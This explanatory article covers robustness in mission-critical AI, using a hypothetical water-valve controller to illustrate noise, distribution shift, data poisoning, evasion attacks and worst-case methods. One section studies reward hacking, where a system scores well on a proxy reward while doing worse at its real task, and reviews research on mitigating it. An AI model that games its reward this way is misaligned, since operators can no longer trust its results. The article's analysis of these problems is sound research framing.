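# Robustness of AI systems that make mission-critical decisions

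## What mission-critical robustness asks of an AI system

Robustness is the ability of an AI system to keep its losses within a stated limit under a stated kind and amount of error or change. It matters most where a decision is mission-critical, meaning that a wrong one leads to deaths, large financial losses or the loss of an essential service. Software already makes or shapes such decisions in banking, medicine, transport and public utilities, and much of it learns from data instead of following rules written by engineers. A learned system can do well in trials and still go wrong in service, for example when a sensor drifts, the surroundings change, or somebody records the wrong outcome and the system learns from the record.

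### One decision, step by step

A hypothetical valve controller on a city's water network reads pressure gauges and can close a large main when it estimates that the pipe has burst. Its designers trained it on past readings. In service, it keeps learning from reports that the utility's operators file, often days later, on whether the pipe had actually burst.

At 3:10 one morning, a pressure gauge reads 2.0 bar instead of the 3.2 bar usual for that hour. The reading may be wrong because the gauge has drifted, frozen at an old value or been tampered with. From the reading, the controller estimates, say, an 80 per cent chance of a burst. This estimate can be wrong even if the gauge is right. A fire crew opening a hydrant causes a similar drop, and the training data may not include a night like this one. The controller then orders the valve shut, but the order may arrive late or the valve may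 jam halfway. Shutting the valve may also be a poor choice even if the estimate is sound, for example if a hospital draws water from that main.

The outcome then depends partly on luck. A crew may dig and find a cracked pipe, or it may find nothing, in which case a closure that made sense on the evidence was unnecessary. The operator's report provides the feedback last, but it may name the wrong main or repeat the controller's conclusion because the operator trusted it and never checked. If the controller leaves the valve open during a small burst, perhaps nobody goes out or files a report.

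A bad report can have effects beyond the night in question because it changes the rule the controller uses for later decisions, whereas a bad reading spoils only one decision.

Real utilities face most of these problems. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and eight other agencies, representing seven countries in total, wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) about AI in the computer systems that run physical plant. The agencies note that good sensor data is hard to collect across a scattered network, that models lose accuracy as production processes change, and that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further human error. They write that AI "may not be reliable enough to independently make critical decisions" in industrial settings, and they advise operators to limit its active control of plant without a human in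 the loop. The valve controller, which closes mains on its own, is a questionable design under that advice.

### The Berkeley agenda

*A Berkeley View of Systems Challenges for AI* (Stoica, Song and colleagues, 2017) stated the general requirement that systems deciding on people's behalf must be "robust to uncertainty and errors in inputs and feedback". Most AI systems at the time made decisions every second or faster, but they trained offline and received updates once a day, or at best once an hour. The Berkeley group wanted systems that learn continually, so that a car could learn from other cars how to handle oil on the road. This led to their concern with robustness, because a system that learns continually also takes in bad feedback continually.

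They singled out two problems. The first is learning from noisy or adversarial feedback, where the labels or rewards are wrong, whether by accident or deliberately. Their example was Microsoft's Tay chatbot, which took on "a dark personality" after exposure to Twitter messages. The second is deciding on unforeseen or adversarial inputs, which training never covered or which an attacker has designed to mislead. Security researchers call the hostile version of the first problem data poisoning, in which an adversary corrupts the training data. A contractor who earns a fee per call-out and files false burst reports is poisoning the valve controller's feedback. They call the hostile version of the second an evasion attack, in which the adversary alters the system's input at the moment of decision, for instance by changing a stop sign slightly so that a car's software classifies it as a yield sign.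 Tampering with a pressure gauge to get a main shut is also attempted evasion.

As remedies Stoica and colleagues proposed several kinds of support from the surrounding computer system:

- Records of data provenance, which connect a change in the system's behaviour to the data source that caused it. If the valve controller started closing mains too eagerly in March, its engineers could trace the change to one depot's reports, remove them and replay the learning without them.
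- Noise models for each source, so that the system can discount a gauge with a known fault.
- Confidence intervals for decisions, along with a way to flag inputs unlike anything in training.
- Safe defaults for those flagged cases, such as a car slowing to a stop, or a handover to a human operator.

The last item is harder for a water main than for a car because neither valve position is safe in every case. When a main bursts, leaving the valve open floods the street, but closing it leaves hydrants dry.

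This was a research agenda, and it offered no experiments to show that the remedies work. It stated that no effective protection against evasion existed. Six years later, *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023), a philosophical analysis of robustness in machine learning, still described the common defences as only partially successful, because each tends to work only against certain attacks.

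The demand for robustness now appears in law and official guidance. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. For systems that keep learning after sale, it also requires eliminating or reducing the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. In the United States, *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a concept note from the national standards institute NIST, lists graceful degradation and fail-safe operation among the stringent requirements of infrastructure. One of its examples is a plant-monitoring system whose operators watch for changes that take the environment outside the conditions in which the system has been verified.

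### Noise, shift and reliability

Noise is the difference between a recorded input or feedback signal and the true one. If the pressure is 3.2 bar and the gauge shows 3.0, the noise is minus 0.2 bar. It is also noise when a crew finds a burst but the report records none. Some noise is random and averages out over many readings, but if a gauge always reads 0.2 bar low, the average of a thousand readings will also be 0.2 bar low.

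Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system meets in use and those in its training data. It can make a system fail even when every gauge is accurate. Freiesleben and Grote cite a model for diagnosing diabetic eye disease that matched certified ophthalmologists in training. In a field study in Thailand, it could not grade many of the images because the clinics had taken them in poor light. Freiesleben and Grote distinguish natural shifts like this one from shifts caused by an adversary and shifts caused by the model itself. The valve controller could easily cause the last kind, because once it starts closing mains, pressures in the neighbouring pipes move in patterns that the training data never contained.

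Reliability means doing the required task correctly and consistently over repeated use in stated conditions. This is close to the international standard definition that NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) adopts. If a utility's controller has decided correctly through five mild winters, it is reliable in mild winters, but the utility can infer little from that record about how it will handle the first hard frost. *Reliability in Machine Learning*, by Grote, Genin and Sullivan, starts from the same problem, that models that are accurate under training conditions fail in deployment, sometimes spectacularly.

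Many definitions of robustness cover only stability. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), for example, measures robustness by comparing a system's performance with and without a disturbance to its data, learning program or software framework. By that measure alone, a valve controller that never closes a valve is perfectly robust, since gauge errors cannot make it perform any worse. Freiesleben and Grote avoid this problem by presupposing a model that already works under training conditions. Defining robustness by a limit on losses also avoids it, because a controller that ignores every burst will exceed any sensible limit.

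### Chance and ignorance

Uncertainty about a burst can come from chance (aleatoric uncertainty) or from ignorance (epistemic uncertainty). The usual test, presented in Hüllermeier and Waegeman's survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), is whether further information could reduce the uncertainty. Suppose that half of all drops to 2.0 bar come from bursts and half from hydrants. A controller that measures only pressure cannot tell which kind of drop it faces, even if it has learned this proportion exactly, so this uncertainty is aleatoric. If it has recorded only four such drops, it is also uncertain about the proportion itself. This uncertainty is epistemic, because more records would reduce it.

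Whether uncertainty is due to chance or can be reduced by learning depends partly on the system's design. If the controller is given a flow meter that distinguishes hydrants from bursts, it can learn what was previously chance, but the pattern is more complicated and takes more data to learn. Hüllermeier and Waegeman conclude more generally that the two kinds of uncertainty are not absolute and depend on the context.

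Collecting more data may not reduce a system's uncertainty if the data all come from familiar conditions. Suppose the utility connects an eastern district whose pumps may or may not shut down at night, and all the training data come from the west. A drop to 2.0 bar in the east is routine if the pumps do shut down, but means a burst if they don't. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) analyses a similar two-region example and proves that unlimited further data from the familiar region leave the uncertainty unchanged, while a single observation from the other region removes it. Young therefore distinguishes ignorance that more of the same data will remove from ignorance that only data from elsewhere will remove.

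A little data from the unfamiliar region helps, but slowly. Young shows that the number of samples needed grows in inverse proportion to the share that comes from that region. If one reading in 10,000 comes from the east, a batch of 1,000 readings will contain no eastern readings about nine times in ten. The same paper casts doubt on the common practice of measuring ignorance by training several copies of a model and seeing how far they disagree. Under some training regimes, the disagreement shrinks towards zero while the ignorance does not shrink. The proofs use purpose-built examples, so they show that the failure can happen but not how often it does in working systems. For the valve controller, a larger archive of western readings does not justify confidence in its decisions in the east.

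### Robust to what?

People often call a system robust without defining the term. The survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) found the notion ill-defined across the branches of machine learning that use it, and Freiesleben and Grote point out that the word is missing from the indexes of three of the field's most influential textbooks. Their own definition has four parts: a target, which should stay stable; a modifier, which changes; a domain, the range of changes under consideration; and a tolerance, the largest acceptable change in the target. A target T is robust to a modifier M if every change m in the domain changes T by at most the tolerance α. The right tolerance depends on the stakes. Freiesleben and Grote would set it much lower for a model that supports clinical decisions than for one that filters emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

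A claim of robustness has to specify the type of error, its size, and the permitted loss. Suppose, with invented figures, that the valve controller closes the main whenever the gauge shows less than 2.5 bar. True pressure is 3.2 bar on a normal night and 2.0 in a burst. If the gauge is wrong by up to 0.3 bar either way, it shows at most 2.3 in a burst and at least 2.9 on a normal night, so the controller makes no mistakes. If the gauge is wrong by up to 0.6 bar, it can show 2.6 in a burst, and the controller then leaves the valve open. If the utility permits no missed bursts, the controller is robust to gauge errors of up to 0.3 bar but not to errors of up to 0.6 bar.

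A system may also be robust to errors in its inputs but not to errors in its feedback. Suppose operators log a series of real bursts as false alarms, and the controller responds by lowering its threshold to 1.9 bar. It will then miss a burst at 2.0 bar, even if the gauge reading is accurate.

Even technical terms that look precise can be ambiguous. In *Machine Learning Testing*, "global" adversarial robustness means robustness for all inputs, not just one test case. In the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), "global" robustness means that the analysis considers several input deviations in combination. A controller that withstands one faulty gauge on every possible night could be globally robust in the first sense but not the second. According to the white paper, the results of any such analysis depend strictly on how "small" and "perturbation" are defined. The EU AI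 Act's phrase "as resilient as possible" specifies neither a size of error nor a permitted loss, so someone else has to set both before an engineer can test for it.

### Why average accuracy misleads

Accuracy is easier to state than robustness. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* summary, the instructions for a high-risk system must declare its accuracy levels and the metrics used to measure them. But an average over all decisions counts every error equally, and errors in mission-critical work are seldom equally serious.

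Suppose, again with invented figures, that a missed burst costs €500,000, a needless closure costs €5,000, and 10 of every 10,000 decisions involve a real burst.

| Controller | Bursts missed | Needless closures | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never closes | 10 | 0 | 99.90% | €5,000,000 |
| Closes readily | 1 | 100 | 98.99% | €1,000,000 |

The less accurate controller makes ten times as many mistakes but loses only a fifth as much money. If a timely closure prevents the whole loss, and closing costs nothing when there is a burst, the controller should shut the valve whenever the chance of a burst exceeds 5,000 ÷ 505,000, or about 1 per cent. Tuning it for accuracy would raise that threshold to 50 per cent.

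The ranking depends on the costs. If a needless closure costs €100,000 because the main also feeds a hospital, the controller that closes readily now loses €10.5 million, more than twice as much as the one that never acts. NIST advises developers to consider false positive and false negative rates, and to bear in mind that some failures cause more harm than others. The cost of an error can also rise with repetition. If false alarms wear operators down, as CISA warns, the hundredth needless closure may cost more than the first because operators no longer hurry to check.

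### Five answers

Researchers and engineers pursue robustness in five main ways. Some seek guarantees by choosing the decision whose worst result is least bad across an uncertainty set, the range of possible worlds they want to guard against. Others try to work out how each source adds noise to an estimate, then correct for it. A system can also abstain when its confidence is low, taking a safe default or passing the case to a person. Safety engineers tend to assume that some component will inevitably err, and they design the rest of the system so that the error does little harm. Some AI researchers expect much of the problem to shrink as models become more capable, since a better model should make fewer mistakes.

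## Guaranteeing results against the worst case

A utility seldom knows in advance what will cause its next bad reading, and a correction designed for one kind of fault does little against others. A designer taking the worst-case approach therefore specifies only the maximum size of the error, then looks for a decision rule whose results stay acceptable under every error up to that size.

The best argument for the view is that the guarantee holds whatever caused the error. If an engineer proves that the valve controller tolerates any gauge error of up to 0.3 bar, the proof covers every error within that limit, whether it comes from drift, a frozen reading, tampering or a fault nobody has thought of yet. An attacker who can move the reading by only 0.3 bar can do no more damage than the worst error of that size. Good average performance does not protect against an attacker who can wait for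 the one night in a thousand when the controller fails.

In *Robust Convex Optimization*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998) stated the idea in a general form. They studied planning problems in which the planner knows only that the data lie in an uncertainty set, and they required every constraint to hold for all values in the set. Later papers often describe the worst case as the choice of an "adversary", which is a device for writing proofs. The guarantee is the same whether or not anyone is attacking.

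### Ten sensors, one of them broken

Suppose a pumping station has ten temperature sensors. Nine read 20 degrees, and the tenth, which has a broken wire, reads 1,000. The mean is 118 and the median is 20. If the broken sensor read a million instead, the mean would rise to about 100,000 and the median would still be 20.

The statistician Peter Huber proposed the standard model of this situation in 1964. Each observation comes from the distribution

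(1 − ε)P + εQ

where P is the process under study, Q is any distribution at all, and ε is the fraction of contamination. Nobody has to know anything about Q. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, work with a harsher version, in which an adversary first looks at the sample and then replaces up to a fraction ε of it. Huber's adversary can only add bad points. The stronger one can also remove good ones, like a contractor who invents call-outs and also loses the reports of bursts he failed to find.

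One measure of an estimator's resistance to bad data is its breakdown point, the largest fraction of contaminated data it can tolerate before its error can grow without limit. The mean has a breakdown point of zero, because a single bad value can shift it by any amount. The median's is one half. If the working sensors in a group of ten all read 20, the median stays at 20 when four others give wild readings, but jumps to 510 when five read 1,000.

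The influence function measures the effect of a very small amount of contamination at one particular value x. If T is the estimator and δₓ is a distribution that always gives x, then

IF(x) = limit, as ε → 0, of [T((1 − ε)P + εδₓ) − T(P)] / ε

The influence of a reading x on the mean is x minus the true mean, so a reading twice as far out has twice the influence. For the median of a bell curve with standard deviation 1, the influence is about 1.25 in size, however far out x lies. The median therefore resists extreme values, but on clean, bell-shaped data it needs about 57 per cent more observations than the mean for the same precision.

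Some error remains even with the best estimator. Diakonikolas and Kane explain why with two bell curves whose means lie slightly apart. An adversary can mix different junk into each so that the two contaminated distributions are identical, and nobody can then tell which curve was the real one, however much data they have. With 10 per cent contamination and a standard deviation of 1, a short calculation shows that this works for means up to about 0.28 apart. Any estimator must therefore be wrong by at least about 0.14 in one of the two cases. The median's worst error at that level of contamination, given unlimited data, is also about 0.14, so no estimator can have a smaller worst-case error for this problem. Kamath (2025), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, writes the median's error as the sum of two terms. One shrinks as 1/√n with the number of observations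 n, and the other is proportional to the contamination and does not shrink with more observations.

Extreme values can also be genuine. The damage from a burst water main is usually modest but occasionally enormous, so a few huge claims can distort the average even if nobody has tampered with the records. Kamath treats robustness to such values as a separate kind of robustness, and it matters most to people who can tolerate very few failures. Suppose a designer wants an estimate that goes badly wrong at most once in a million times, and knows only that the variance is at most 1. Up to constant factors, the best error the mean of n observations can guarantee is 1,000/√n. Median of means, which divides the data into batches, averages each batch and takes the median of the averages, guarantees an error of about 3.7/√n.

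### Four hundred gauges at once

A real controller has to estimate many quantities together. Suppose that each night's record contains one pressure reading from each of 400 gauges, and that the engineers want the typical pattern across the network. If they take the median of each gauge separately, contamination can shift each median by an amount of order ε. These errors combine by the Pythagorean theorem, so the total distance from the truth can reach √400 × ε, or 20ε. In general it is of order ε√d, where d is the number of variables.

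The Tukey median, known since the 1970s, is a better generalisation. Any flat cut through a point divides the data in two, and the Tukey median is the point whose most uneven cut leaves the largest share of the data on the smaller side. Its error is of order ε however many variables there are, but finding it is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in all cases. Diakonikolas and Kane describe an alternative with the same accuracy, but the number of directions it checks grows exponentially with the number of variables. For 400 gauges, that is something like 2⁴⁰⁰ directions, too many for any computer to check.

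Discarding the nights farthest from the centre doesn't solve the problem either. If 400 gauges vary independently, each with standard deviation 1, an ordinary night lies about √400 = 20 units from the centre. An adversary can place 5 per cent of the records at the same distance, all in one direction. None of these records is unusually far out, but together they shift the mean by 0.05 × 20 = 1 unit.

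According to Kamath, every method before 2016 either took time exponential in the number of variables or had an error that grew polynomially with that number. Huber complained in 1997 that the proposed methods could not handle even a medium-sized problem, such as a table of 2,000 rows and 50 columns.

### How filtering works

In 2016, Diakonikolas, Kamath, Kane, Li, Moitra and Stewart gave a fast algorithm whose error does not depend on the number of variables, and Lai, Rao and Vempala independently gave one whose error depends on it only slightly. The approach that caught on in practice is filtering, which looks only for bad records that move the mean and can detect them because they also increase the variance.

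To see why, suppose that a fraction ε of the records shifts the mean by δ in some direction. Since they make up only a fraction ε of the data, they must lie on average δ/ε away from the true mean in that direction. Variance counts squared distances, so they add at least

ε × (δ/ε)² = δ²/ε

to it. In the example of the 400 gauges, δ is 1 and ε is 0.05, so the bad records add about 20 to a variance that ought to be 1. An adversary can avoid this by keeping the bad records close to the good ones, but then they do little harm. At 3 units from the centre, 5 per cent of the records shift the mean by only 0.15. If the bad records lie in random directions instead, their effects on the mean largely cancel out.

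The algorithm makes use of this as follows:

1. It computes the mean of all the records and their covariance matrix, which gives the variance in every direction.
2. It finds the direction of greatest variance, the top eigenvector of the matrix.
3. If the variance in that direction is no more than slightly above 1 (the permitted excess is of order ε log(1/ε)), it returns the mean and stops.
4. Otherwise it looks at the records along that direction alone, and finds a distance beyond which there are many more records than a bell curve allows.
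5. It deletes the records beyond that distance and goes back to the first step.

With the 400 gauges, almost no good record should lie more than 10 units from the mean along the suspicious direction, but 5 per cent of the sample does, and one pass removes those records. When the contamination is subtler, the algorithm needs several passes and also deletes some good records. Diakonikolas and Kane's analysis requires at least two thirds of the deleted records to be bad, so the data get cleaner with every pass. The final error is of order ε√log(1/ε), slightly worse than the theoretical minimum.

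Step 3 is useful in itself because engineers can check the data's variance without knowing which records are bad. If the variance is small in every direction, the data's mean is close to the true mean, provided that the contamination does not exceed ε and the good records behave as assumed.

The guarantee depends heavily on that last condition. Diakonikolas and Kane show that no method can work if the good data may follow any distribution, since an adversary could then remove all information about the true mean. If engineers can assume only that the variance is bounded, not that the data have thin tails like a bell curve, the best possible error rises to order √ε. For 1 per cent contamination that is about 0.1, compared with about 0.02 in the bell-curve case, again leaving out constants.

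Turning the theorem into working software also took some effort. In *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018) report that a straightforward implementation removed no outliers in many realistic cases because its thresholds were too conservative, so they tuned the thresholds on data instead. In their simulations, the error of every earlier method grew with the number of variables, while theirs stayed close to what sampling noise alone would produce. They also tested the method on a well-known genetic dataset in which the two main directions of variation reproduce a map of Europe. A small number of corrupted samples ruined the map, and filtering restored it.

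The data requirement is still a problem for a utility. The number of records needed is of order d/ε². For 400 gauges (d) and 5 per cent contamination (ε), that comes to 160,000 records, which would take more than 400 years to collect at one a night. Recording every minute would be faster, but readings from consecutive minutes are similar, and the theory assumes independent records.

Filtering also poses a danger specific to mission-critical work, because the unusual minority of records may be valid. Suppose that 3 per cent of the archive comes from nights of hard frost, when pressures across the network move together. These records have the statistical pattern that filtering is designed to remove, so the algorithm would delete them. Its estimate of an ordinary night would improve, but the controller would lose the records it needs for the next frost. Contamination in Huber's sense is data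 from a process other than the one under study, so somebody has to decide whether a frost belongs to that process.

Assuming the worst about the bad data also means ignoring what may be known about its form, which can allow more accurate estimates. Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Multivariate Robust Mean Estimation Under Mean-Shift Contamination*, studied outliers that scatter in the same way as good data but around the wrong centre, such as readings from a gauge with a constant offset. Under Huber's model, an error of the order of the contamination rate remains however much data is collected. Under this milder model, their fast algorithm can get as close to the truth as the user likes, but the number of samples it needs grows exponentially in one over the square of the permitted error.

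### From estimates to decisions

A good estimate of tonight's pressures does not settle what to do about them, especially when tonight's decision affects tomorrow's situation. The usual model for such problems is the Markov decision process, which Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, presents in a set of lecture notes. At each step the system is in some state s and takes an action a. It moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s, a, s′) and collects a reward r(s, a, s′). A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The value V(s) of a state is the total discounted reward that the best policy can expect from there, and it satisfies the Bellman equation:

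V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s, a, s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′.

The weak point is P, because engineers have to estimate these probabilities from records, and the best policy can be very sensitive to them. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, whose journal version appeared in 2005, replaced the single estimate with a set of candidates U(s, a) for each state and action. Nilim and El Ghaoui reached essentially the same equation in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2005):

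V(s) = max over a of [ min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)] ]

For each action, the system calculates the expected result under the least favourable probabilities in the set, then takes the action whose worst-case expected result is best.

For example, a system might choose between action A, which gains 10 with an estimated probability of 0.9 and otherwise loses 50, and action B, which always gains 3. A's expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it beats B. But if the probability of success could be as low as 0.85, A's worst-case expected value is 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 50 = 1, and the robust choice is B. The robust choice switches from A to B when the lowest possible probability falls below about 0.883, so an overestimate of less than two percentage points can make A the worse choice. Compared with A, B gains an average of 1 less per decision if the true probability is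 0.9, and 2 more if it is 0.85.

Iyengar proved that the main results of ordinary dynamic programming carry over to the robust version if the sets are "rectangular", meaning that the adversary's choice of probabilities for one state and action does not limit its choices for any other. Grand-Clément credits this property with making efficient computation possible. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that for certain sets centred on the estimated model, a robust update takes about as long as an ordinary one, because the inner minimisation reduces to a penalty term.

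In a looser kind of rectangular set, the adversary chooses separately for each state but jointly across the actions available there, so the best policy may have to randomise. Grand-Clément remarks that randomised policies are hard to explain to practitioners, for example when choosing medical treatments. A water utility would have the same difficulty explaining a random decision to cut off a hospital's supply.

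### Uncertainty about whole distributions

Many decisions depend on a full distribution of outcomes instead of one probability. Distributionally robust optimisation handles these by taking the estimated distribution P, drawing a boundary around it, and choosing the action with the best expected reward under the worst distribution inside:

max over a of [ min over Q with D(Q, P) ≤ ρ of the expected reward under Q ]

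D is some measure of the difference between two distributions, and ρ is how much difference the designer wants to guard against.

A common variant has no hard boundary and charges the adversary for moving away from P. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026), which concerns the training of language models on human ratings, works this out for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. With a price β per unit of divergence, the worst-case value of an uncertain reward r is

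−β log E[exp(−r/β)]

where E is the average under the original distribution. The adversary's best move is to multiply the probability of each outcome by exp(−r/β) and rescale, which shifts weight towards the low rewards.

For action A with β set at 1,000, the adversary can change the probabilities very little, and A's value falls only from 4 to 3.8. With β at 100, the adversary raises the probability of losing 50 from 10 to about 17 per cent. A is then worth 2.1, and B becomes the better choice because its reward is certain, so it is worth 3 at any β.

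### When the rewards are wrong

So far, what will happen has been uncertain, but the value of each result has been known. A system that learns from feedback may also have wrong estimates of those values. The simplest setting for studying this is the bandit problem, named after slot machines. A learner repeatedly chooses one of K options and sees only the reward of the option it chose. Its regret is the difference between what it earned and what it would have earned by always choosing the best option. When rewards are random and nobody has tampered with them, good algorithms keep the regret over T rounds to the order of log T.

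These algorithms are efficient because they quickly give up on options that look poor, often after on the order of log T trials. An adversary who corrupts those few trials can make the learner abandon the best option for good. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2018), addressed this by running several copies of the learner in parallel. Some copies learn from only a small random share of the rounds, so they are exposed to little of the corruption, and they can overrule the faster copies. Regret then grows in proportion to C, the total amount by which the adversary has altered the rewards, and the learner does not need to know C in advance.

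In that result, C multiplies the regret the learner would have had without corruption. In *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019), Gupta, Koren and Talwar made the effect of C additive. Their algorithm's regret is of order K × C, plus a term that grows only with powers of log T. The algorithm never abandons an option completely, but tries those that look poor less and less often. Some loss of order C is unavoidable. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an adversary with budget C can make the best option look worthless for roughly the first C rounds, and no learner could identify it as the best during that time.

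How much this guarantee helps the valve controller depends on how C grows. If one dishonest contractor files 50 false reports and then loses his contract, C is at most 50, and the damage per decision approaches zero over the years. If 5 per cent of all reports are false indefinitely, C grows in proportion to the number of decisions, and the guarantee allows a permanent average loss of order 5 per cent. This is similar to the error of order ε that remains in the median under Huber's model.

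Rewards can also be systematically wrong, because the measured reward, or proxy, only stands in for the real aim. Reward hacking occurs when a system earns a high proxy reward while doing worse at its real task than a reference policy, such as existing practice. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r under the reference policy. They then train the system to do well under the worst of all the reward functions that fit this assumption.

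They solved the adversary's part of the problem exactly, which gives a lower limit on how much a new policy improves the true reward over the reference. In units of the true reward's standard deviation, the limit is

r × E − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − E²)

E is the new policy's average proxy score, scaled so that the reference policy scores 0 with a standard deviation of 1. χ² measures how far the situations and actions the new policy produces depart from those of the reference policy. Suppose r is 0.8 and E is 1. If χ² is 2, the guaranteed improvement is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. If the policy departs further from existing practice to achieve the same score, raising χ² to 5, the limit falls to −0.4 and no improvement is guaranteed.

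In tests on five simulated tasks, Liu and colleagues found that their method had better worst-case rewards than an earlier one that optimises a single fixed proxy with a penalty for departing from the reference policy. Their method's results also varied less as they changed the correlation. The guarantee depends on the true reward being in the set, and covers only policies that stay within what the reference policy has already done. In situations the reference policy never visits, nothing in the data limits how bad the true reward could be. If the operators have never closed the main that feeds the hospital, a controller trained this way will not close it either, even when it should.

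### Is it too cautious?

The most common complaint about worst-case methods is that they give up too much average performance, and in the extreme case they do. Suppose the uncertainty set contains every probability of a burst from 0 to 1. Using the earlier figures, the most the controller can lose is €500,000 if it leaves the valve open and €5,000 if it closes it, so it closes the main whatever the gauges show. With 10 bursts in 10,000 decisions, it would lose about €50 million on needless closures, ten times as much as a controller that never closes the main would lose on missed bursts.

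Rectangular sets can cause a milder form of the same problem, since they let every estimate take its worst value at once. Suppose a repair plan has ten stages in a row, each with an estimated success rate of 0.9 that might really be 0.85. The estimated chance that all ten succeed is 35 per cent. The worst case in a rectangular set puts every stage at 0.85, which gives 20 per cent. If engineers think at most one of the ten estimates is wrong, the worst case is 33 per cent. Grand-Clément's notes cover sets with this kind of limit under the name "Lightning-Does-not-Strike-Twice". These sets are usually more realistic, but because they are not rectangular, the simple equation does not apply to them directly.

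Caution can also look better than it is if researchers count only the disasters it prevents. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reduces the value of an action when five value estimates disagree about it or when simulated human raters do. In a 10-by-10 grid containing deceptive rewards, this cut visits to the traps by 93.6 per cent. The average reward was 1.23, compared with about 166 for the standard method. Singha explains that the low figure is intentional, because the standard method's reward comes from the traps, but a score that low does not show whether the cautious system also did its job. The paper's trap counts are also hard to reconcile, with 10 visits for the method in one table and 274 in another, both for the last 100 episodes on a 10-by-10 grid. The method also relies partly on disagreement among copies, which Young showed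 can vanish while the ignorance remains.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) measures unfamiliarity differently, for language models that generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. A small model learns to predict a fixed target on familiar data, and a large prediction error on a new answer lowers that answer's score. The paper reports less reward hacking in experiments and proves an improvement over using the original score alone in a simplified linear setting.

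One reply to the complaint is to use the data to set the size of the set. Suppose the 0.9 estimate for action A comes from past cases. With 100 cases, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval reaches down to about 0.84. A is then worth only 0.5 in the worst case, and B is the safer choice. With 10,000 cases, the interval reaches down only to 0.894, so A is worth at least 3.6 and becomes the better choice again. The switch happens at about 1,250 cases. A designer who uses this method is cautious when there are few records and less cautious as they accumulate. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024), a review of robust Markov decision processes, cites work that builds sets from data in a similar way.

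Another reply is to replace the single worst outcome with an average over bad ones. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, at level α is the average result over the worst α share of outcomes. For action A, the worst 20 per cent is a 10 per cent chance of losing 50 and a 10 per cent chance of gaining 10, so the CVaR is −20. It rises to 3.3 at a level of 90 per cent and to the ordinary average of 4 at 100 per cent. B is the better choice at levels below about 86 per cent. By setting α, a designer can choose any degree of caution between the average and the worst case.

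CVaR is itself a worst case over all distributions that multiply no outcome's probability by more than 1/α. When α is 86 per cent, the chance of losing 50 can rise from 10 to about 11.7 per cent, the same tipping point as before. Shapiro (2014) relates rectangularity in multistage problems to the theory of coherent risk measures, which include CVaR.

### Who chooses the set?

Somebody must supply a number for each of these methods: the contamination ε, the radius ρ, the price β, the correlation r or the level α. Critics object that the guarantee is only as good as that number. Defenders can answer that every method relies on assumptions about error, and that these methods at least make them explicit, so a regulator can dispute them. If a system is claimed to withstand gauge errors of up to 0.3 bar, for example, an inspector knows what to measure. This answer is fair, but it doesn't settle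 what the number should be.

Sizing the set from data answers only part of the objection. A confidence interval covers error from having few records, but not the ignorance that Young describes, which only records from elsewhere can remove. The set's shape also matters. A set based on Kullback–Leibler divergence can change the weights of outcomes that the original distribution considers possible, but cannot add outcomes to which it gives zero probability. Sets based on other measures, such as the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far probability has to move, can include new outcomes. An engineer choosing between them decides whether the controller should prepare for events that have never happened.

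Kamath notes that algorithms for robust estimation can usually run without being given the fraction of contamination, and the algorithms for corrupted bandits do not require C, the amount of corruption, as an input. Their losses grow with the actual amount of corruption. The advantage is that nobody has to guess the amount beforehand and get worse results if the guess is too high. But a utility that has to keep its losses below a stated limit still needs to know how much corruption to expect, or it cannot tell whether the limit will hold.

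## Modelling the noise and correcting for it

A utility that has to find out how much corruption to expect can also find out what form the corruption takes. If a gauge always reads 0.2 bar low, an engineer who has compared it with an accurate gauge can correct it by adding 0.2 bar to every reading. Knowing only that the error is at most 0.2 bar, the engineer would have to allow for errors in either direction for as long as the gauge is in use.

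The case for modelling the noise is that most errors have ordinary causes and therefore follow patterns. Gauges drift in one direction as they age, and a contractor paid per call-out tends to report too many bursts. Engineers who learn the pattern can correct for it, and they give up less performance than they would by guarding against every possible error of the same size. They also don't have to repair individual records, because a system can learn from data with many wrong labels if its designers know how often, and in which direction, the labels tend to be wrong.

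### Labels flipped at random

In the simplest model, every report has the same chance η of being wrong about whether a main burst, independently of the case and of the other reports. Angluin and Laird showed in 1988 that for any η below one half, a system can still learn an accurate rule by choosing the one that disagrees with the fewest reports.

To see why, take a rule that is wrong in a share e of cases. It disagrees with a report when exactly one of the two is wrong, which happens in a share

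(1 − e)η + e(1 − η) = η + (1 − 2η)e

of cases. This number rises with e, so a better rule still has fewer disagreements than a worse one. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, a survey of the theory, describes this as the noise preserving the order of the rules.

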